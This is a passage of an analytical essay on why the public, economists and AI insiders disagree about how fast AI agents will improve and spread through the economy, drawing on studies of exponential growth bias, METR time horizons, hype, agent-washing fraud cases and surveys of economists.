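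The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people underestimate exponential growth. They gave participants series such as a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the answer is around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved their answers.

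The bias also appeared when the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff offered a representative sample of Americans money for good answers to questions about compound growth. They estimated in 2016 that about a third ignored compounding altogether.

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading rapidly. Participants in the first study perceived the virus's growth as roughly linear. In the other two, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this mistake, and those participants expected more growth and supported social distancing more strongly. This seems to conflict with the 1975 result, perhaps because a warning about a specific error works better than a general lesson.

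Also in 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele described to participants a country with 974 cases that were increasing by 26% a day. At that rate it would have about a million cases after 30 days, but only about 13,000 if distancing cut the growth to 9% a day. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases distancing would prevent. They underestimated by less when the researchers expressed the growth as a doubling time. When the researchers asked how much time distancing would gain, the median participant answered correctly.

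In a global online experiment, Ritwik Banerjee, Joydeep Bhattacharya and Priyama Majumdar showed people several weeks of case counts from a real epidemic and asked them to predict later weeks. The predictions curved upward much less than the actual counts did, but people who saw the raw numbers did better than those who saw a graph.

None of these experiments were about AI, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that an agent's 80% time horizon has doubled from 0.75 hours to 1.5 hours in four months. (The four-month doubling time is illustrative, though it is close to METR's recent estimate.) If the doubling continues, the horizon needs log₂(8/1.5), or 2.4, more doublings to reach eight hours, which takes about 10 months. If it instead grows by 0.75 hours every four months, the remaining 6.5 hours take 8.7 steps, or about 35 months. After 35 months of continued doubling, the horizon would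 be nearly 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks.

Two people who agree on every measurement so far can therefore disagree by two years about when AI agents will be able to do eight-hour tasks, and by a factor of 80 about the length of task agents will be able to handle three years from now. This kind of bias would make forecasts nearly agree at first and then diverge, as they do in both the Anthropic survey and LEAP.

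Extending the trend in a straight line can't fully explain the public's forecasts, though. Someone who started from the three hours that LEAP's public expected at the end of 2026, and added 0.75 hours every four months, would reach eight hours by early 2029. The public's median date, 2037, is about eight years later. LEAP also asked for a date, and Schonger and Sele's participants did best when they had to think about time. So the people who answered 2037 probably weren't extending the trend at all, either because they didn't know the history or because they expected something to stop it.

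Insiders also underestimate AI progress, as Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast showed. The introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* describes Clark as having repeatedly underestimated it, though he still predicted economic growth of only 3% to 5%. But insiders often see evidence that corrects their expectations. Clark writes that everyone at his company watches METR's time horizon graph. A new point appears on it every few weeks, which makes a straight-line forecast hard to maintain.

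### The unreliability that users see

Many people who think AI is overrated have used it plenty and watched it fail at simple things. They are right that it does.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked 18 models each question six times.

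On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers. The five averaged 86% on this measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. The worst of the 18 models, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 19%, although it was right 69% of the time on single tries.

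Under this standard, a single error greatly lowers a model's score. Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times and gets 23 of the 24 attempts right. For the question it missed once, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and only five avoid the error, so the model scores one third for the whole family. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 tries in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors cluster, and they get some questions wrong every time. Users can learn to work around such predictable failures, which they couldn't do if the errors were random.

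Models also fail these questions more often than they fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, which is lower than the best models' score on the whole test.

People and models fail at different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy, were among the models' weakest skills, and visual perception errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. An assistant that can't count mugs looks more stupid than one who makes a mistake in a long deduction, even if the first makes fewer mistakes overall.

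Models are becoming more consistent on single questions answered without tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 50% to 74% on the 16-try standard between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI's Astra went from 83% to 92% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. For agents, Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy.

METR's fitted curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them with high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, and it completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time, it completes only four-minute tasks 99% of the time. The curve is least trustworthy at its ends, so the four-minute figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. Still, an employer who can't check the work and can't tolerate one failure in a hundred is right to consider such an agent almost useless for long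 jobs.

That employer has good reason to expect a delay, but not to expect slow progress. If the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, it would grow from four minutes to three hours in a little over five doublings, which would take about two years at METR's recent rate and three at its long-run rate. LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks specified 80% success, so the need for near-perfect reliability doesn't justify an answer of 2037.

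### When the doubling stops

Epidemics also supply the best reply to people who worry about exponential growth bias. If Schonger and Sele's 974 cases kept doubling every three days, within ten weeks the country would have more cases than there are people on Earth. But real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune. By the summer of 2020, a straight line drawn through the March figures would have been much closer to the truth than continued doubling.

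AI's growth is also limited, most obviously by money. In his October 2025 speech, Clark said that spending on infrastructure for training AI at the frontier labs had been tens of billions of dollars that year and would be hundreds of billions the next. Three more tenfold increases would take that spending past the output of the world economy. Better methods could keep agents improving after budgets level off, but if larger budgets have driven part of METR's trend, that part can't continue for long.

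How much this matters depends on how far ahead someone is forecasting. Shumer's warning that no computer work is safe in the medium term will prove right only if rapid progress continues for years and extends to work much messier than METR's tasks. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than two doublings, so the public's date of 2037 could be right only if the doubling stopped almost immediately.

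## The case that industry forecasts are hype

People who know very little about AI agents can still have good reason to doubt developers' forecasts. Developers make money from high expectations, and people who made similar promises about AI in the past missed their dates by decades. If this is why outsiders expect slow progress, using the latest agent for an afternoon might not change their minds, because their doubts are more about the developers than the product.

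### How promises raise money

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain why new technologies attract big promises. Nobody can show what a technology is worth before it reaches the market, so expectations keep its development funded until then. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays promoting AGI, applies the same idea to AI, arguing that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

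Suppose a founder tells investors that her agents will do an accountant's work in three years. A fund afraid of missing out gives her $500 million, and engineers who would have joined a bank join her instead. A rival then announces its own accounting agents. None of these people knows whether three years is realistic, but far more money and skill is now going into accounting agents than if she had said nobody knows how long they will take.

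*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay in MIT Technology Review, reports an unnamed AI executive's remark that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further away, the executive said, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, and if it were closer there would be no point. This is one anonymous remark and may have been a joke, but it is what the sociologists would predict.

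However, the theory applies to accurate forecasts as well as inflated ones. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chip makers planned around his forecast, and it held for decades partly because they did. If promises about agents attract investment that improves agents, hype should speed up progress, at least until investors lose patience. A listener therefore can't judge whether a forecast overestimates the pace of progress just from knowing that it helps raise money.

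### Promises nobody can check yet

Most hype is short-lived because buyers find out what the product does once it goes on sale. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Such promises are nearly impossible to check now, and he argues that they can hold investors' attention for much longer than ordinary hype can.

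He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use AGI for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters tell a new story when an old one disappoints. If AGI doesn't cure a disease by the expected date, they can say that the real goal was always economic growth, or that the date was only a guess.

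The vagueness of the term "AGI" makes forecasts about it easier to hype. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts this with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which tested whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. A profit test like that doesn't measure ability, and a drug that sold well enough could pass it. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s and later co-founded DeepMind, told Heaven that he didn't have an especially clear definition in mind and was thinking of a field of study.

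But several of the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves collects have dates. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which would mean between 2030 and 2038 if "a few" is two to five. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named 2030. All three predictions can publicly turn out to be wrong. A better example of deep hype is the statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, because no arrival date after 2025 would count against it.

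Deep hype is also a better description of talk about AGI than of forecasts about agents. Someone who predicts that an agent will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028 has named a test, a pass mark and a year. Belsunces Gonçalves largely assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible. His paper is theoretical and relies on statements he selected from AI leaders, and he doesn't compare AGI with technologies whose promoters made equally grand promises and kept them. So he can explain how an empty promise could survive for a long time, but he can't show how likely the promise of AGI is to be empty.

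### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) takes up his point in discussing how to regulate "Impossible AI", systems that cannot do what their sellers claim.

If a company says its software can read employees' emotions from their faces, and a critic writes that bosses will soon know what everyone at work is feeling, the two disagree about whether this would be good, but readers of either will come away believing that the software works. But a 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what someone feels.

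Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends the charge of hype to warnings that AI will wipe out humanity. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, makes a similar accusation in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view* (Barfield, 2025). He thinks companies that have invested heavily need the investment to pay off, and he parodies their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it".

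There is some evidence that warnings about AI can help the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for 25 years that AGI would probably kill everyone. According to Heaven, Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. But Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building AGI, so he is not trying to promote a product. His warnings may have helped AI companies anyway, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

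Vinsel's complaint is partly about which technologies researchers choose to study. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, describes a later piece in which he argues that critical researchers tend to study the newest hyped technology, which few people use yet, and neglect older ones that are already doing harm. That is a good argument about what academics should work on, but it gives little evidence of how fast the newest technology is improving.

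### "Understands", "reasons" and "believes"

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*, argue that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and that enthusiasts and doomsayers both wrongly believe such systems are on the way to becoming powerful minds. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes to them the view that hype mixes fact with fantasy to win attention and customers, and adds that human-sounding language helps create the misperceptions that hype depends on.

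A company might report, for example, that its model "realised its mistake and decided to try again", when in fact the program produced an error and then different text. Readers assume the model has the other qualities of a person who realised a mistake, including common sense. They may then expect it to do well at tasks nobody has tested it on.

Bender and Hanna could be right about this and the forecasts for agents could still be right. In METR's file-conversion task, the agent's output either matches the examples or doesn't, and a programmer can use correctly converted files whether or not the agent "understood" the format. The objection matters more where nobody can check the result, because people then have to judge an agent by how it sounds.

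Heaven attacks the idea of AGI itself. He compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because the belief is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, offers hidden knowledge, and promises salvation. His best example is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Many enthusiasts found it disappointing, but instead of doubting that AGI was attainable, they predicted that it would arrive later. Heaven grants that the comparison is imperfect and that AI researchers have produced real, often astonishing results. He also quotes David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in about five years. Krueger considers the charge that belief in AGI is a matter of faith "completely backwards" and thinks the sceptics are denying the obvious.

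A sensible forecaster moves a date back after mildly bad news, so doing this isn't in itself a sign of irrational belief. GPT-5 also turned out to be a poor reason for giving up. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, and about six months later, on a revised set of tasks, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at around 12 hours. Refusing to say in advance what evidence would change their minds would count against the believers, and people who talk only about "AGI" without defining it can always refuse.

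### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The critics can also point to AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

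The most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Barfield cites it as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that bigger language models would not lead to human-level AI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights another result, that 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

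The 76% figure is easy to misread because respondents gave no date for AGI and no forecast for agents. A respondent could believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect that idea within five years, or expect agents built with current methods to do a week's programming long before AGI exists. The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear. In September 2024, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and some respondents might have counted such training as a current approach and others as the new idea AGI needed.

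The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, bears more directly on hype. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and 36%, or about 170 people, chose this one. People who are annoyed by hype were more likely to choose it. Of those who did, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matched the reality. The chapter interprets this as meaning that people overrate AI, but a researcher who believed the public was badly underestimating AI would also have disagreed. The chapter's interpretation is probably right for most respondents, since 74% said that hype was driving the direction of AI research.

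A majority of the same respondents wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks on their accuracy. (How large a majority is uncertain. The chapter gives a total of 59%, made up of 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed.)

These opinions date from early 2025, and AI has changed a lot since. When AAAI published the report in March 2025, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured for any model was about an hour, roughly a twelfth of Claude Opus 4.6's. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics.

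This should worry anyone who took the survey to mean that AI was about to stall, but it doesn't refute the 76%. An agent that does well on METR's tasks is still not AGI, and the labs did more than make their models bigger. The Brooks chapter cites a November 2024 estimate by Gartner, a business intelligence company, that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that five months later OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up.

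### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling ordinary software, such as a chatbot or a program that follows a fixed script, as an AI agent. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents did. Gartner sells advice on which products to buy, so it benefits when the market is confusing, and its count depends on how it defined an agent. But US authorities have brought cases against companies whose claims were much worse than loose wording.

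In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could go to an online shop, choose the right size, fill in the delivery details and pay, which would have made it an AI agent. According to the prosecutors, the app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically, and workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

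In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, found that Presto Automation had made misleading statements about its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help. Another company, DoNotPay, advertised its chatbot service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission said DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

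None of these companies was a frontier lab, and workers filling in forms in the Philippines are not evidence about what Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can do. But customers have trouble making that distinction. For example, a restaurant owner might have paid for an AI order-taker in 2024 and later learned that a person on another continent had been correcting it. If a salesman calls her in 2026 to offer an agent that really can manage her bookings, she has good reason to hang up, even though she will miss something useful.

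### Sixty years of missed dates

AI researchers were overpromising long before anyone sold agents. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which they still can't four decades after his deadline.

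Simon's forecast was decades too early, even though he was a university professor with no financial stake in an AI company and later won the Nobel prize in economics, partly for his work on how people make decisions.

AI has lost funding before when its results disappointed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding for it shrank. A second "AI winter", as researchers call these collapses in funding and interest, followed in the late 1980s. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and found them costly to maintain and prone to fail on unusual cases. The historian Thomas Haigh, whom Brooks's chapter cites, blames that winter on the bursting of a hype bubble.

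Researchers have been wary of hype ever since. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) traces their public complaints about it to at least the 1980s, and describes a 1987–88 study of neural networks by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA interviewed hundreds of researchers and produced a 600-page report that treated the excitement with caution. DARPA also intended the report's sober tone to help show why the field deserved military funding.

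Self-driving cars are probably the most familiar example of a failed technology forecast. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected most of his company's rides to be in autonomous cars within five years. Neither prediction came true. Brooks's chapter adds that forecasts for self-driving trucks, which proved wildly optimistic, had led social scientists to study what new jobs displaced truck drivers might take.

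But many things that people promised too early did eventually arrive. By spring 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. A few weeks after AAAI published its report, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, although it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat.

Simon and Newell's chess forecast took about four times as long to come true as they said, and a listener might stretch AI forecasts by the same factor. In May 2026, METR's long-run trend pointed to agents completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time before the end of 2027, about 20 months later. Multiplying those 20 months by four moves the date to early 2033. Even this rather harsh adjustment gives an earlier date than the public's median answer in LEAP, which was 2037.

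### How false alarms lower expectations

Someone who hears many predictions fail learns to give the next one less weight, and the effect can be large. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance that agents will take over most of her work within five years, and then hears a lab's chief executive say that they will. If she believes that executives say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, she should raise her estimate to 50%. If years of missed dates have persuaded her that they also say it 80% of the time when it is false, she should raise it only to 11%.

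A bookkeeper who discounts executives' forecasts is behaving sensibly, but she may still badly underestimate agents. Because executives have made the same claim in good years and bad, hearing it again doesn't help her judge whether it is now true. She needs another source of evidence, such as a trial in her own office or a test by someone who isn't selling agents.

The discount also spreads from one product to another. Brooks's chapter uses a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ask readers to imagine a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. People use "AI" in much the same way for a driverless car that never arrived, a chatbot that invents court cases and an agent that rewrites 50,000 lines of code, so the failure of one can damage the reputation of the others.

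Some people discount claims about AI without having a particular false alarm in mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's risks at Cambridge, told Barfield that talk of super-AI provokes "this sort of immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. In Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay treats how intense the excitement about AGI is as a reason for suspicion in itself.

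Research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms have an effect in some circumstances, but that it is hard to determine. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common, presumably because fewer residents took shelter. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But a decade later, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

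Memories of failed predictions probably influence researchers, journalists and officials more than the public. Few people outside the field have heard of Simon's forecast or the AI winters, and Brooks's chapter suggests that generative AI may be the first AI that most people in the world have knowingly encountered. A slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is the opposite of a false alarm. No survey has yet tested whether people who remember more failed predictions expect slower progress from agents.

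### What an interested speaker's word is worth

AI developers benefit when people believe their forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. Their word alone is therefore not enough reason to accept the forecasts, but their commercial interest doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Judging them requires direct evidence of what AI agents can do.

The blog post *AGI Hype* shows how easy it is to treat the motive behind a forecast as evidence about whether the forecast is true. It compares who gains under different outcomes and concludes that the AI industry does best if policymakers concentrate on AGI and AGI never comes. The post concedes that nobody can present evidence of what industry leaders intend, and it takes no position on when AGI will arrive. Yet it recommends treating their talk of AGI as a public relations distraction at least as much as a technical insight. One reader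 objected that AGI could be just as close even if such predictions mostly served as hype. The post's author replied that policymakers should weigh research from across the field instead of relying on Sam Altman, which is good advice but doesn't favour either a fast or a slow forecast.

Critics have interests too. An academic who fears another AI winter has a reason to keep expectations low, and a writer can build a following by debunking hype as well as by spreading it. Most people who talk about AI for a living have some motive of this kind, so a motive alone is not enough reason to dismiss a claim.

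Financial excess and technical progress can also occur together. The dot-com crash of 2000 wiped out many companies whose investors had been right about how important the internet would become. CFG accepts that some AI start-ups may have inflated valuations and shaky businesses, but points to an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. That figure comes from a company that sells AI models and deserves checking, though customers can check a price more easily than a forecast.

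LEAP's superforecasters help show how much to discount industry forecasts, because as a group they have no stake in a frontier lab. They could be wrong, but any distrust they had of company promises did not bring them close to the public, which expected agents to handle eight-hour tasks nine years later than the superforecasters did. However, they were forecasting scores on METR's software tasks. A chief executive who says that agents will soon replace half of all office workers is making a much larger claim, and there is no comparable test for it.

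## The case that capable agents will change the economy slowly

Whether agents replace half of all office workers depends on how readily offices can put them to use, as well as on what the agents can do. Suppose an insurer buys an agent in January that can assess routine claims as well as its staff can. Before the agent can settle any claims, the company has to connect it to an old records system, write down the unwritten rules that experienced staff follow, and decide who is responsible when a claim is wrongly refused. A manager who expects little to change by the following January may well be right, even if agents' time horizons have grown sevenfold by then.

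Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

### The brakes at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies use it to build applications, such as coding agents. Diffusion is the spread of those applications into ordinary use, which may require firms, laws and habits to change.

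Invention could slow because computing power is expensive and AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas (they neglected neural networks for decades). But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Applications take longer to build where mistakes can cause harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, by driving, collecting data and then driving in harder conditions, but the process took two decades because every round put people at risk. An agent that books travel can do less damage than a car, but a company still won't let it learn by making thousands of mistakes on customers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately at each firm.

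Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

Even where nobody's life is at stake, people need time to reorganise their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for factories' productivity. Owners had replaced steam with electric power but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the production line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

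This argument is about jobs and output and doesn't apply to crime. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter that an attacker can misuse a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. An official who correctly expects the job market to change slowly could still be unprepared for AI-assisted hacking.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling of very rapid adoption as a cognitive bias. People who got the internet in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to become affordable, and by then many had practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it launches, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion slightly faster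 but makes it feel dramatically faster. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

They also divide diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations restructure around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun even in software. He said the framework holds only if there is no sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. A similar caveat had appeared in a footnote to the 2025 guide.

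The keynote also covered tests of agents' reliability, in which Narayanan's team compared models that three frontier labs had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds every time it tries the same task, rose by only five to ten percentage points.

This finding is in tension with the claim that better models won't remove the barriers, because labs can make agents more reliable. If unreliability is the main thing stopping the insurer, then some of the apparent slowness in diffusion is a shortage of capability, and the delay could shrink quickly once agents become dependable. Obstacles outside the agent, such as old records systems and liability law, would remain.

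Electricity is also only one precedent. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But in the version on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, the blogger objects that AI's impacts can arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies. The objection to the analogy is fair, but it doesn't help a manager plan for the next five years.

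### Software, where agents arrived first

Diffusion should be fastest in software, because programmers adopted agents early and few regulations restrict their use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that it is slow even there. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

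Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software developer's job. Suppose a project takes 24 days, eight of them spent on code, and an agent cuts those eight days to one. The project now takes 17 days, so the team can finish about 41% more projects a year. Even if the code took no time, the gain would be only 50%.

That limit applies only while people do the other two-thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because companies need somebody accountable for what they ship and people move on to harder decisions once AI can make the easy ones. This is the weakest part of their case. Agents already run tests and fix what fails, and METR's staff have found that the newest models are much better than those from a year earlier at tasks that need judgment. Even if companies always want a person to answer for their software, they may want fewer people than they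 have now.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of US software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than the economists would have expected without AI.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tries to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy first without an assumed rate of AI progress, then under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The scenarios were much like those in the disputed LEAP question. In the rapid scenario,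 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, barely above the recent average. Their most common reason was that new technology takes time to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

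Even if AI progress were rapid, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. The AI specialists expected 3.7% and 5.3%. The median Anthropic employee's answers in the company's own survey implied growth of 17.1% in 2030. The economists did expect large changes in work by 2050. Under rapid progress, their median forecast had the share of adults working or looking for work falling from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs.

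The public did not seem to expect especially slow progress in this study. On average, it gave the rapid scenario an 18.1% chance, compared with 14.0% from the economists and 12.6% from the superforecasters. This is hard to reconcile with LEAP, where the public's date for eight-hour tasks was years later than everyone else's. A minority who gave very high probabilities could have raised the public's average, and the two surveys asked different things of different people. Still, the result is a reason to be less confident that the public always expects slower progress.

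Slow diffusion also can't justify the public's LEAP answer of 2037, because the question was when an agent would pass a test, and an agent can do that before any firm has bought it.

### What the economists disagree about

The economists' forecasts were spread out, and Karger and colleagues calculated where the spread came from. In effect, they ran a lottery. They picked a scenario according to the probabilities the economists gave it, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that this economist thought plausible in that scenario. For 2030, the resulting growth rates had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The variance, which is the square of that number, divides into four parts:

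| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

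Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Where they do disagree, it is far more about how the economy will perform at a given level of AI than about how likely that level is. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

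An example shows why the figure in the last row is so small. Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Both expect economic growth of 3.4% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Ana's overall forecast is therefore 2.5% and Ben's is 2.6%, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. If both instead expected rapid progress to bring 17% growth, Ana's forecast would be 3.9% and Ben's 5.3%, even though their disagreement about the pace of AI would be the same.

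The 0.3% is therefore small partly because most of these economists think even rapid progress would raise growth by only about a percentage point. The same disagreement about the pace of progress would matter much more among people who expected explosive economic growth. Cunningham could be right about the dispute between economists and the heads of AI labs, and Karger and colleagues could also be right about the dispute among economists.

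The 16.1% also includes differences that aren't about AI, because two economists who disagree over immigration or trade will forecast different growth in every scenario. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which of the two is more likely. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario combines office work with robotics, so two people who answered "rapid" may have had different technologies in mind.

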